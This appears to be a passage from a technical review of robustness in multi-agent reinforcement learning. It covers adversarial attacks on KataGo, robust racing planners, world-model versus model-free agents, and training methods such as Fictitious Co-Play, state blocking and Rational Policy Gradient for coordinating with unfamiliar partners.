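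In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo's network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. KataGo's search uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops, so the network's error carries over unless the search goes deep enough to reach the capture.

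*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on later networks that had trained on such positions. The table combines results from both studies. A visit is one step of search, and KataGo is already superhuman with a few thousand visits per move.

| Network under attack | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First ring attacker | No search | 100% |
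| Original | First ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | First ring attacker | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | First ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Trained in nine rounds against attackers | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Trained in nine rounds against attackers | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Trained in nine rounds against attackers | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

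Search helps, but it helps the original network only a little for the computing time it takes. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures for that network, 82% and 72%, come from 50 games each, with 95% intervals of about 69–90% and 58–83%, so even that fall is uncertain.

When the network from the nine rounds of training used eight times as much search, it almost eliminated one attack. But a different attacker still won 42% of games against the same network, even when the network used far more search. How well search protects a network therefore depends on which weakness the opponent exploits.

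A test can also overstate how much planning protects an agent if the opponent does not account for that planning. An earlier attacker from Wang and colleagues tricked KataGo into passing too soon, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the attacker won only 15%, but it had planned its moves as if KataGo did no search. When it simulated KataGo's search as well, it won 88%.

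Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, created unusual positions directly instead of training an opponent to reach them. They took 19 recorded games and looked for positions where adding one irrelevant stone made KataGo choose a losing move. They found such positions in 16 of the games when KataGo used its network alone, in 19 with 5 simulations per move, in 18 with 10, in 15 with 25 and in 4 with 50. The rise from 16 to 19 may be chance, but there is no sign that a very short search helps. With two added stones, KataGo was still vulnerable in 13 of the 19 games at 50 simulations.

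The fall at 50 simulations is partly a result of the test's design. A move counted as a mistake only if KataGo with 800 simulations and a hint disagreed with it, so the test mostly finds errors that longer search corrects. Some of the errors also had little to do with lookahead. The network relied heavily on which move was played last, and averaging its outputs for the original and reordered move histories reduced the number of vulnerable games from 16 to 11 without any search.

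### A racing planner that allows for its own mistakes

The planners in the grid tasks act as if their beliefs were correct. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that allows for errors in its beliefs as it drives a one-tenth-scale racing car against one opponent. Sinha and colleagues used self-play to produce 160 strong racing policies, then chose ten varied ones as prototypes. During a race, the planner keeps a probability w_i that the opponent drives like prototype i and updates it from the opponent's recent movements.

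For each trajectory it might follow, the planner computes the cost c_i if prototype i is the opponent. An ordinary planner would minimise the expected cost, Σ w_i c_i. This one minimises the highest expected cost under any alternative belief q that is close enough to w:

max over q of Σ q_i c_i, subject to Σ w_i (q_i/w_i)² − 1 ≤ ρ.

The constant ρ sets how far q may differ from w. Suppose the planner assigns probability 0.9 to a polite opponent and 0.1 to an aggressive one. Overtaking has a cost of 1 against the polite opponent and 5 against the aggressive one, while staying behind has a cost of 2 against either. The expected cost of overtaking is 1.4, so an ordinary planner overtakes. With ρ = 1, the aggressive opponent has probability 0.4 under the worst permitted belief. This raises the expected cost of overtaking to 2.6, so a robust planner stays behind.

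To save time, the planner draws eight prototypes from its current belief and applies the rule to them. At the strongest setting in the study, ρ = 8, the rule allows every possible q, so the planner prepares for the worst of the eight. As it identifies the opponent, more of the eight draws are the same prototype, so the planner becomes less cautious.

Sinha and colleagues tested the planner in simulation against two opponents from outside the population. The first predicted the other car's path and planned a route around it. The second chose lanes using reinforcement learning and a safety rule. Each column of the table gives the planner's win rates from 400 races against the prototypes and 180 against each unfamiliar opponent.

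| Opponent | Weak hedging, fixed belief | Weak hedging, updated belief | Strong hedging, fixed belief | Strong hedging, updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prototypes | 59.3% | 58.8% | 49.8% | 59.0% |
| Route planner | 63.3% | 68.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Lane switcher | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 73.9% |

Updating its belief helped the planner most when it hedged strongly, adding 23 points against the route planner and 17 against the lane switcher. When the planner updated its belief, strong hedging was clearly better than weak hedging only against the lane switcher. The planner won more often against the unfamiliar opponents than against the prototypes, probably because the prototypes were the best drivers from its own population.

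This result looks better for planning than the grid results do, but the planner had an easier task. In simulation it knew the other car's exact position, so a wrong prototype could worsen only its prediction of where that car would go next. The study did not compare the planner with a model-free learner, so it shows that a planner can cope with opponents from outside the population, but not that it copes better than PPO would. On real cars, Sinha and colleagues tested only an opponent from the population, and the planner needed about four times as many observations to identify it as in simulation.

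### Learned world models and model-free agents

Very few studies directly compare agents that use learned world models with model-free agents when a scripted co-player changes. The closest experiments each lack something needed for that comparison.

Some studies have no model-free agent, as with Orsula's air-hockey players. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tested a Dreamer-type agent that had to avoid a predator, which either chased the agent or cut it off. When the predator switched strategy, the standard agent tended to freeze briefly, while a version whose world model kept two hypotheses reacted quickly. The paper attributes the freezing to the standard model averaging two incompatible futures. If the agent should flee left in one and right in the other, the average favours neither direction.

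The evidence for this is weak. The report of freezing is based on watching recorded games. The average scores over five seeds were −8.79 for the new version and −9.21 for the standard one, with standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.80. The new version scored higher in four of the five seeds, which would happen often by chance. More elaborate versions, meant to improve on the new one, scored −27 and −54.

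*STORI* (2025), a benchmark that adds several kinds of randomness to Atari games, tested DreamerV3 and another world-model agent. It left out model-free agents because they would have needed much more computing to give meaningful results. That computing requirement may be one reason there are few comparisons between model-based and model-free agents.

Other experiments change the environment rather than a co-player. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) trained a world-model agent and two model-free agents, SAC and TD3, to steer a vehicle that explores its surroundings, then tested the frozen policies in an unfamiliar maze. The world-model agent's return fell by 18%, from 315.8 to 260.4, compared with 36% for SAC and 45% for TD3. A new layout doesn't change the laws of motion, so a model that has learned them stays useful. A new co-player can invalidate what a merged model has learned, so this advantage may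 not carry over to changes in co-players.

#### NashDreamer and the worst possible opponent

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) makes the most careful comparison between learning with and without a world model, although it uses no scripted co-players. It runs two model-free training methods for two-player games, RNaD and MMD, with and without a learned world model, giving both versions the same amount of real experience. The world model is split, since it receives both players' actions. At test time, each player's policy acts without lookahead.

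Instead of choosing new opponents, Holeček and Lisý looked for the worst one. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they froze the trained policies and found a best response to each. Their measure, NashConv, is

u(BR(π₂), π₂) − u(π₁, BR(π₁)),

where u is the first player's return and BR(π) is a best response to π. It adds up what the two best responses gain between them, and is zero when neither policy can be exploited. A policy with low NashConv has little to lose from any rule shift, compared with what it could guarantee itself.

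Exact calculation required too much computation in two of the games: a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Battleship on a 5 × 5 board. For these games, they trained ten PPO opponents against each side and used the most successful, so the results are lower bounds. The table gives the average over ten seeds at the end of training, where lower is better.

| Training method | Goofspiel, no model | Goofspiel, world model | Battleship, no model | Battleship, world model |
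|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNaD | 0.356 | 0.168 | 1.155 | 1.169 |
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.763 | 1.022 | 0.817 |

The world model made RNaD's policies much less exploitable in Goofspiel and, to a lesser degree, did the same for MMD's in Battleship. Based on the reported spread between seeds, the 95% intervals for these improvements are roughly 0.08 to 0.30 and 0.13 to 0.28, respectively. The model made no clear difference by the end of training in the other two pairings of algorithm and game. A third of the way through training, RNaD's exploitability in Battleship was lower with the model (1.199) than without it (1.416), but this gap later closed as the version without the model improved.

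Much of the model's benefit is faster learning. In a hidden-information version of noughts and crosses, RNaD with the model needed about a quarter as much real experience to match the final result of RNaD without it. A model-free agent with easy access to a simulator could make up the difference by training for longer.

The world model can also make policies worse. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, the default model failed to distinguish the players' private cards, and policies trained with it were more exploitable than those trained without it. Retuning brought the results close to those of RNaD with a store of past games, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card. The cause was the random deal, not a change of opponent, so training against an imagined opponent works well only if the model also represents the game correctly.

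Differences in exploitability don't always show up in ordinary matches. In Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý found no difference in head-to-head win rates between the versions with and without a world model, even though a dedicated opponent could exploit one much more than the other.

### When each kind of agent loses less

Suppose a planner's model predicts every policy's return with the new co-player to within an error e, and the search finds the policy with the highest predicted return. The chosen policy's true return is then at most 2e below the best policy's, because the model overestimates the chosen policy by at most e and underestimates the best policy by at most e. The planner therefore does better than a frozen PPO policy whose regret with the new co-player is greater than 2e.

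With known co-players and an exact environment model, e is small unless the search runs out of particles or depth, as it did in foraging and for the evader. With unfamiliar co-players, e can be large, and the inequality then provides no useful guarantee. PPO may lose less in that case, since it doesn't recompute its actions from the wrong model, but its learned policy isn't guaranteed to suit the new co-player either.

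A large e doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Suppose the real driver at the junction never brakes and the nearest candidate on the planner's list brakes half the time. The planner predicts a return of −1.75 for pulling out when the true figure is −4.5, but it still waits, because waiting earns 0.8. A list of candidates can therefore work without the actual co-player if it includes one with the same best response. But if every candidate brakes at least 97% of the time, the planner pulls out.

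Action noise causes a different problem, which none of these experiments tested on planners with candidate lists. Suppose the list contains a cautious driver who always brakes and an aggressive one who brakes half the time, and the planner initially assigns each a probability of 0.5. The real driver is the cautious one with action noise of ε = 0.2, and once fails to brake. The cautious driver on the list has no noise and would never do that, so the probability of the correct candidate drops to zero and stays there for the rest of the episode, however often the driver brakes afterwards.

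Building the same noise into the candidates prevents this. The cautious candidate then fails to brake 10% of the time, so one failure to brake lowers its probability only to 17%, and three normal stops then raise it to 54%. However, the planner takes longer to recognise an aggressive driver, because a single failure to brake is no longer conclusive.

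## Training that narrows the gap

If a planner's candidate models of the co-player include action noise, a single slip doesn't rule out the right model. A designer who expects the co-player to change can take a similar precaution with a learned policy by varying the co-player during training. Most remedies keep the learning algorithm and change only the training partners. They usually lower the return with the original co-player somewhat, because a policy trained to suit many partners rarely suits any one of them as well as a policy trained with that partner alone.

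### Adding noise to the co-player

The simplest remedy is to add action noise to the script during training, which requires changing one line of the simulator. The learner trains with its usual algorithm, and the designer then freezes the policy. Since the folded environment is now P_με, training pushes the policy towards a best response to the noisy script.

At the junction, training with ε = 0.02 changes nothing, because pulling out is still better than waiting. With ε = 0.2, the learner learns to wait. It then scores 0.2 lower with the original script, but 0.35 higher with the noisy script and 5.3 higher with the constant-speed car. Training with noise helps with the constant-speed car only because waiting happens to be the right response to both the noisy script and that car.

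*An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea without a scripted partner. Its method, E3T, builds the training partner by mixing the learner's current policy with a random one, so the partner improves along with the learner but keeps making mistakes. E3T also trains a module to predict what the partner will do, so its results don't measure the effect of noise alone. E3T is model-free. For model-based agents, the nearest evidence is Ghosh and colleagues' finding that random actions in the data improve a world model's predictions, but they did not measure the effect on return when a co-player changes.

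### Self-play and pools of past opponents

In self-play with a pool, the training program regularly saves a frozen copy of the learner. For each episode, it draws an opponent from the current and saved copies, and it updates only the current one. The old copies stop the learner from forgetting how to beat styles it has already met. Training with a pool let Orsula's air-hockey player, which used DreamerV3, beat the specialist, but cut its winning margin against the baseline by more than half. Singh's PPO agents, also trained with a pool, did well against a random player after meeting one in a fifth of their training episodes.

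Self-play works less well when the agents share a reward. In competitive self-play, an opponent gains by exposing the learner's weaknesses, so training keeps revealing them. A teammate that exposes a weakness lowers its own reward, so training steers both agents away from exposing it and the weakness remains. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason cooperative self-play produces brittle agents.

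### Partners of varied skill

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, gives the learner partners that did not learn alongside it:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each: one untrained, one that earns about half of the final reward, and one fully trained.
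3. Train the learner with a partner drawn at random from these 96 copies in each episode.

Partners trained from different random seeds develop different habits, such as which way they walk around the kitchen. Copies saved earlier in training add partners who are clumsy or slow to help. Because the partners are frozen, the learner has to do all the adjusting.

The table gives the average number of soups delivered per Overcooked episode, over five kitchens and five training seeds.

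| Test partner | FCP | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| New untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The training pool already contained 32 untrained agents, so the last row is weak evidence of how FCP performs with unfamiliar kinds of partner. The imitation of human players is a better test. FCP did better with this partner than a learner trained with a different imitation of human players did, and it also scored highest in an online study with 114 people.

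Dropping the earlier copies also shrinks the pool from 96 partners to 32, but the smaller pool doesn't explain the loss. In a separate experiment, FCP with only four seeds, or 12 partners, delivered 8.4 soups when paired with the human imitation, compared with 4.7 for the learner trained with 32 experts. Strouse and colleagues used a model-free algorithm throughout.

### Why covering noise may not cover new rules

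Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, using ten training seeds for each. In one task, four agents start in the centre of a 5 × 5 grid, and each has to reach a different one of four destinations. The other tasks are Overcooked kitchens. In each table cell, the first number is the return with copies of the learner, and the second is the return with partners trained by the same method from other seeds.

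| Task | Plain self-play | Noisy partners (E3T) | FCP | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 990 / 77 | 990 / 131 | 987 / 236 | 982 / 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 121 / 38 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 181 / 98 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 234 / 165 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 176 / 105 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

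In the kitchens, training with noisy partners lowered the return with familiar partners by 8% to 37%. It improved results with unfamiliar partners a great deal in Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring, but made no clear difference in the other two kitchens. FCP lowered the return with familiar partners more, by 11% to 45%, but improved results with unfamiliar partners in all four kitchens.

In the four-destination task, the noisy method kept its full return with copies of itself but lost 87% of it with unfamiliar partners. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four destinations, and each training run can settle on a different one. Suppose a partner that normally goes left would have to take four particular steps to reach another destination. With five possible actions and ε = 0.5, noise produces each of those steps with probability 0.1, and all four in a row with probability 0.0001.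 Even after a few such steps, its policy directs it back towards its usual destination. A learner that trains with this partner practises waiting for it to return, which is the wrong response to a partner that is heading somewhere else.

State blocking, Kang and colleagues' method, produces partners that do the task competently but in a different way. It picks a situation from earlier play and penalises the partners for coming near it, so they must find another route to the reward. The learner isn't told about the penalty and doesn't receive it. It trains with these partners half the time and with copies of itself the other half. In Counter Circuit, removing the blocked partners cut the return with unfamiliar partners from 168 to 38, the same score as E3T.

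The strangers differ between columns, since an FCP learner meets other FCP learners, which are themselves flexible. However, Kang and colleagues report that state blocking, which uses model-free learners, also did best with partners trained by the other methods. They tuned state blocking's settings separately for each environment, which may have helped. In Counter Circuit, FCP's score does not drop with strangers, while state blocking's drops by 78 points but is still 61 points higher than FCP's.

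### Partners that look for weaknesses

A designer can train a partner to find the learner's weaknesses rather than rely on a pool to contain the right partners. In plain adversarial training, the adversary learns to minimise the learner's return while the learner tries to maximise it. In a zero-sum game this means the adversary is trying to win, but in a cooperative task it is trying to make the team fail, and the easiest way to do that is to sabotage the task.

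A small game based on an example from Lauffer and colleagues shows why the learner then learns nothing. The learner picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary rewarded for failure always plays E. The return is then −1 whatever the learner does, so training doesn't favour A or B. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out E. If the learner always plays A, the most damaging choice left is D, which is the best response to a partner who plays B. The learner can improve by playing B more often, until it mixes A and B equally and averages 0.5 with either kind of partner.

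Checking this requirement directly would be impractical for neural networks. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) enforces it with an extra agent, the manipulator, which serves as the adversary's practice partner. Each update goes as follows:

1. Copy the adversary and train the copy for a few steps to cooperate with the manipulator.
2. Pair the copy with the learner and measure their return.
3. Adjust the manipulator so that the same practice would have produced a copy that does worse with the learner. This means differentiating through the copy's training steps.
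4. Train the real adversary for one step to cooperate with the adjusted manipulator.
5. Train the learner to do well with the adversary.

The adversary trains only for joint success, and it harms the learner by acquiring habits that suit another agent. It does a small part of its training with the learner, so the manipulator can't succeed just by leaving the adversary unfamiliar with the learner.

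RPG protects mainly against competent partners that follow an incompatible rule. Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to attack a frozen self-play policy in Cramped Room. The policy had learned to pass its partner clockwise, and it scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an adversary that went anticlockwise.

They also tested learners in a game where two agents earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour but can't see each other's position. They used one attack to search for the partner that gave the lowest return, and another for the partner with the highest regret, meaning one that another agent could work with but the learner couldn't.

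| Learner's training | Return at end of training | Lowest-return attack | Highest-regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RPG, adversary lowers return | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| RPG, adversary raises regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| RPG, agents diversify together | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Training against a regret-seeking adversary raised the learner's score under the harder attack from 0.16 to 0.84. It also appeared to lower the return at the end of training by 0.05, although those returns come from different partners and are only roughly comparable. The lowest-return attack did not reveal the self-play policy's weakness at all. The version in the last row did little better than self-play here, but worked with nearly every partner in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination. Lauffer and colleagues used only model-free learners.

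Methods that build varied pools can also produce partners that sabotage the game, because many of these methods reward each new partner for scoring badly with the earlier ones. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, counted how often this happened in a game where agents had to meet at a landmark and either could end the episode by leaving the area. With a method that had no safeguard, new partners sabotaged 59% of episodes with earlier ones on average. The rate was 9% with CoMeDi, a method that makes agents practise with a suitable partner from some of the situations reached with an unsuitable one. It was 1% when agents used a simulator to practise this way from every such situation.

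For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues replaced the simulator with a version of DreamerV3's world model that receives both players' actions. They used the world model to produce training partners with little compute, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learner with a world model copes better with unfamiliar partners.

### Partners with human delays

In their October 2026 study of cognitively constrained partners, Simmons and colleagues vary the partners' behaviour through slow reactions and imperfect perception. The task is to land a spacecraft, with the learner controlling the main engine and the partner controlling the side thrusters. The partners see the game 80–110 milliseconds late, act 60–80 milliseconds after deciding, pause before the next input, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. Late reactions cause systematic errors, rather than the independent errors that action noise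 produces.

Simmons and colleagues first trained 45 such partners to fly alone, each with its own limits. They then froze the partners and trained the learner with a random one in each episode. Other learners trained with FCP partners, a population of fully trained agents (PBT), or a single partner that learned alongside them (joint learning). All the learners were recurrent PPO agents, so the method has been tried only on model-free learners.

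The study trained ten learners of each type and tested them with new partners from all four families for 6,000 episodes per combination. The changes below are paired by learner.

| Training partners | Same family | Other three families | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | +23.1 to +125.3 |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
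| Joint learning | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | −51.1 to +5.5 |

The constrained partners were the hardest for every type of learner, which inflates the contrast. Learners trained with them were almost bound to do better with other partners, while the other learners met them only in the test. Without the constrained family, the published figures imply a fall of only about 10 points for PBT and 22.5 for FCP, and a small rise for joint learning.

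Learners trained with constrained partners averaged 250.8 across the four partner families, close to PBT at 251.7 and FCP at 244.4, while joint learning averaged 227.7. When Simmons and colleagues compared learners only on families that neither had trained with, the constrained group scored 4.5 points below PBT (interval −11.4 to +1.9) and 4.0 above FCP (−1.8 to +10.0). With the constrained partners, it beat FCP by 20.8 points (0.1 to 43.7) but had no clear lead over PBT. The constrained partners' play was closer to that of 20 human players than unconstrained agents' play was. It is still unknown whether this helps learners work with people, because the planned study with 100 participants has not yet taken place.

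### Working out the partner during the episode

A policy with memory can adapt to each partner instead of settling on one compromise for all of them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which take the whole history of an episode as input, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Half of the training episodes were against another learner. The other half were against a random script defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not given its opponent's identity and had to infer it from the opponent's moves.

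This pool covers both noise and some new rules. "Always defect" is the script with all five numbers set to zero. Tit-for-tat with 1% of its moves flipped cooperates with probability 0.99 in the first round and after the learner cooperates, and with probability 0.01 after the learner defects. But no choice of the five numbers can produce tit-for-two-tats, because it depends on the previous two rounds.

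Weis and colleagues tried the method on a model-free agent, A2C, which is an older relative of PPO, and on a model-based agent. The model-based agent used its sequence model to predict moves and rewards, and simulated how the match might continue before each move. Across ten seeds, both agents learned to cooperate with other learners. When the scripted opponents were left out of training, or the learner was told whom it was facing, the learners ended up defecting against each other. After training on the scripts alone, the model-based agent found the best response to particular scripts within a single episode, but those scripts came from the family it had trained with.

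Adapting made the agents exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the scripts and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to reward cooperation just enough to keep the frozen agent cooperating, and took the larger share of the payoff. A learner that always defected could not be exploited this way, but it would also miss out on cooperation.

TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) present in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, makes the inference explicit. It records games between many different agents and trains a network to predict their next actions from a compressed description of their recent behaviour. It then groups similar descriptions into partner types. A PPO learner trains with simulated partners of each type and is told the type. At test time, the agent gives each of K types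 a weight w and updates it after every partner action:

w̃ ∝ w e^(−ηℓ), then w = (1 − α)w̃ + α/K.

Here ℓ is large if the observed action was unlikely for that type, η sets how fast the weights change, and α sets the small amount of weight returned to every type. Returning this weight solves the earlier problem of the cautious driver whose probability fell to zero after one slip. With two types, η = 1 and α = 0.02, the cautious type keeps a weight of 0.01 after the slip, and six normal stops then raise it above one half.

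Li and colleagues tested TALENTS with 12 new partners in a harder version of Overcooked. GAMMA also generates simulated partners, and the last learner trained directly with the population.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained with the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

TALENTS came first in three kitchens and last in Forced Coordination, where Li and colleagues suspect that the rigid division of jobs leaves little to gain from adapting. When they switched partners halfway through an episode, a version without α kept treating the new partner as the first partner's type, and its reward dropped. Agents also have to identify their partners quickly. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a longer 2025 paper on TALENTS, the PACE agent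 took too long to do this and scored about the same as the learner trained directly with the population. E3T came second to TALENTS, so training with noisy partners can work well in some tasks.

Following a partner's first choice can be a mistake if the partner can also adapt. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains a recurrent PPO learner with some partners that know one way of doing the task and others that can switch between several. The learner tries a better option for three to six steps before giving in to a stubborn partner, while most other methods give in within three. In an assembly task with options of unequal value, it scored 54 out of 100 with adaptable partners, compared with 14 for FCP. Sriraman and colleagues report a loss of 0–5% with stubborn partners, but in two other versions of the assembly task the learner scored about 7 points below the best alternative.

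### When more variety lowers the score

Larger partner pools often help. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, going from 4 seeds to 32 raised the number of soups delivered with the human imitation from 8.4 to 10.6, but going to 128 raised it only to 10.8. *PopGen* (2026) reports a 34% improvement from adding a fourth partner to its pool, and more robust learners as the pool grew further.

But adding a partner to the training pool doesn't guarantee that the learner will prepare for it. Suppose a fraction p of the drivers in the pool never brake, and the learner can't identify them in time. Pulling out then earns 1 − 5.5p on average, which is more than waiting earns as long as p is below 3.6%. One such driver in a pool of 100 therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Sriraman and colleagues found that learners can similarly neglect rare habits in favour of common ones. When they grouped partners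 by habit and sampled each group equally often, return with an evenly mixed set of test partners rose by up to 40%.

Increasing variety can also reduce competence. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) tested different sizes of bonus for diversity among partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Without the bonus, the partners became alike and the learner did badly with strangers. A very large bonus made the partners worse at the game without making them more diverse. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, MEP, a method that explicitly rewards varied behaviour, did worse with strangers than FCP in all four kitchens, scoring 43 against FCP's 140 in Forced Coordination. Their own method also got worse in Counter Circuit when it blocked more than one situation at a time. Wang and colleagues' sales agent, which did worse after training with three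 customers than with one, may be another example.

The clearest drop in score came from combining two kinds of variety. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained learners in many different kitchens. When it added half-random partners, the score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The learning curves suggest that the combination needed a larger network or longer training. In 100 unfamiliar kitchens, learners trained with the half-random partners scored 58.1, compared with 41.7 for learners trained without them but given extra fine-tuning. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) later combined varied kitchens with a population of trained partners with distinct habits. Its learners did better with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens than the existing methods it tested.
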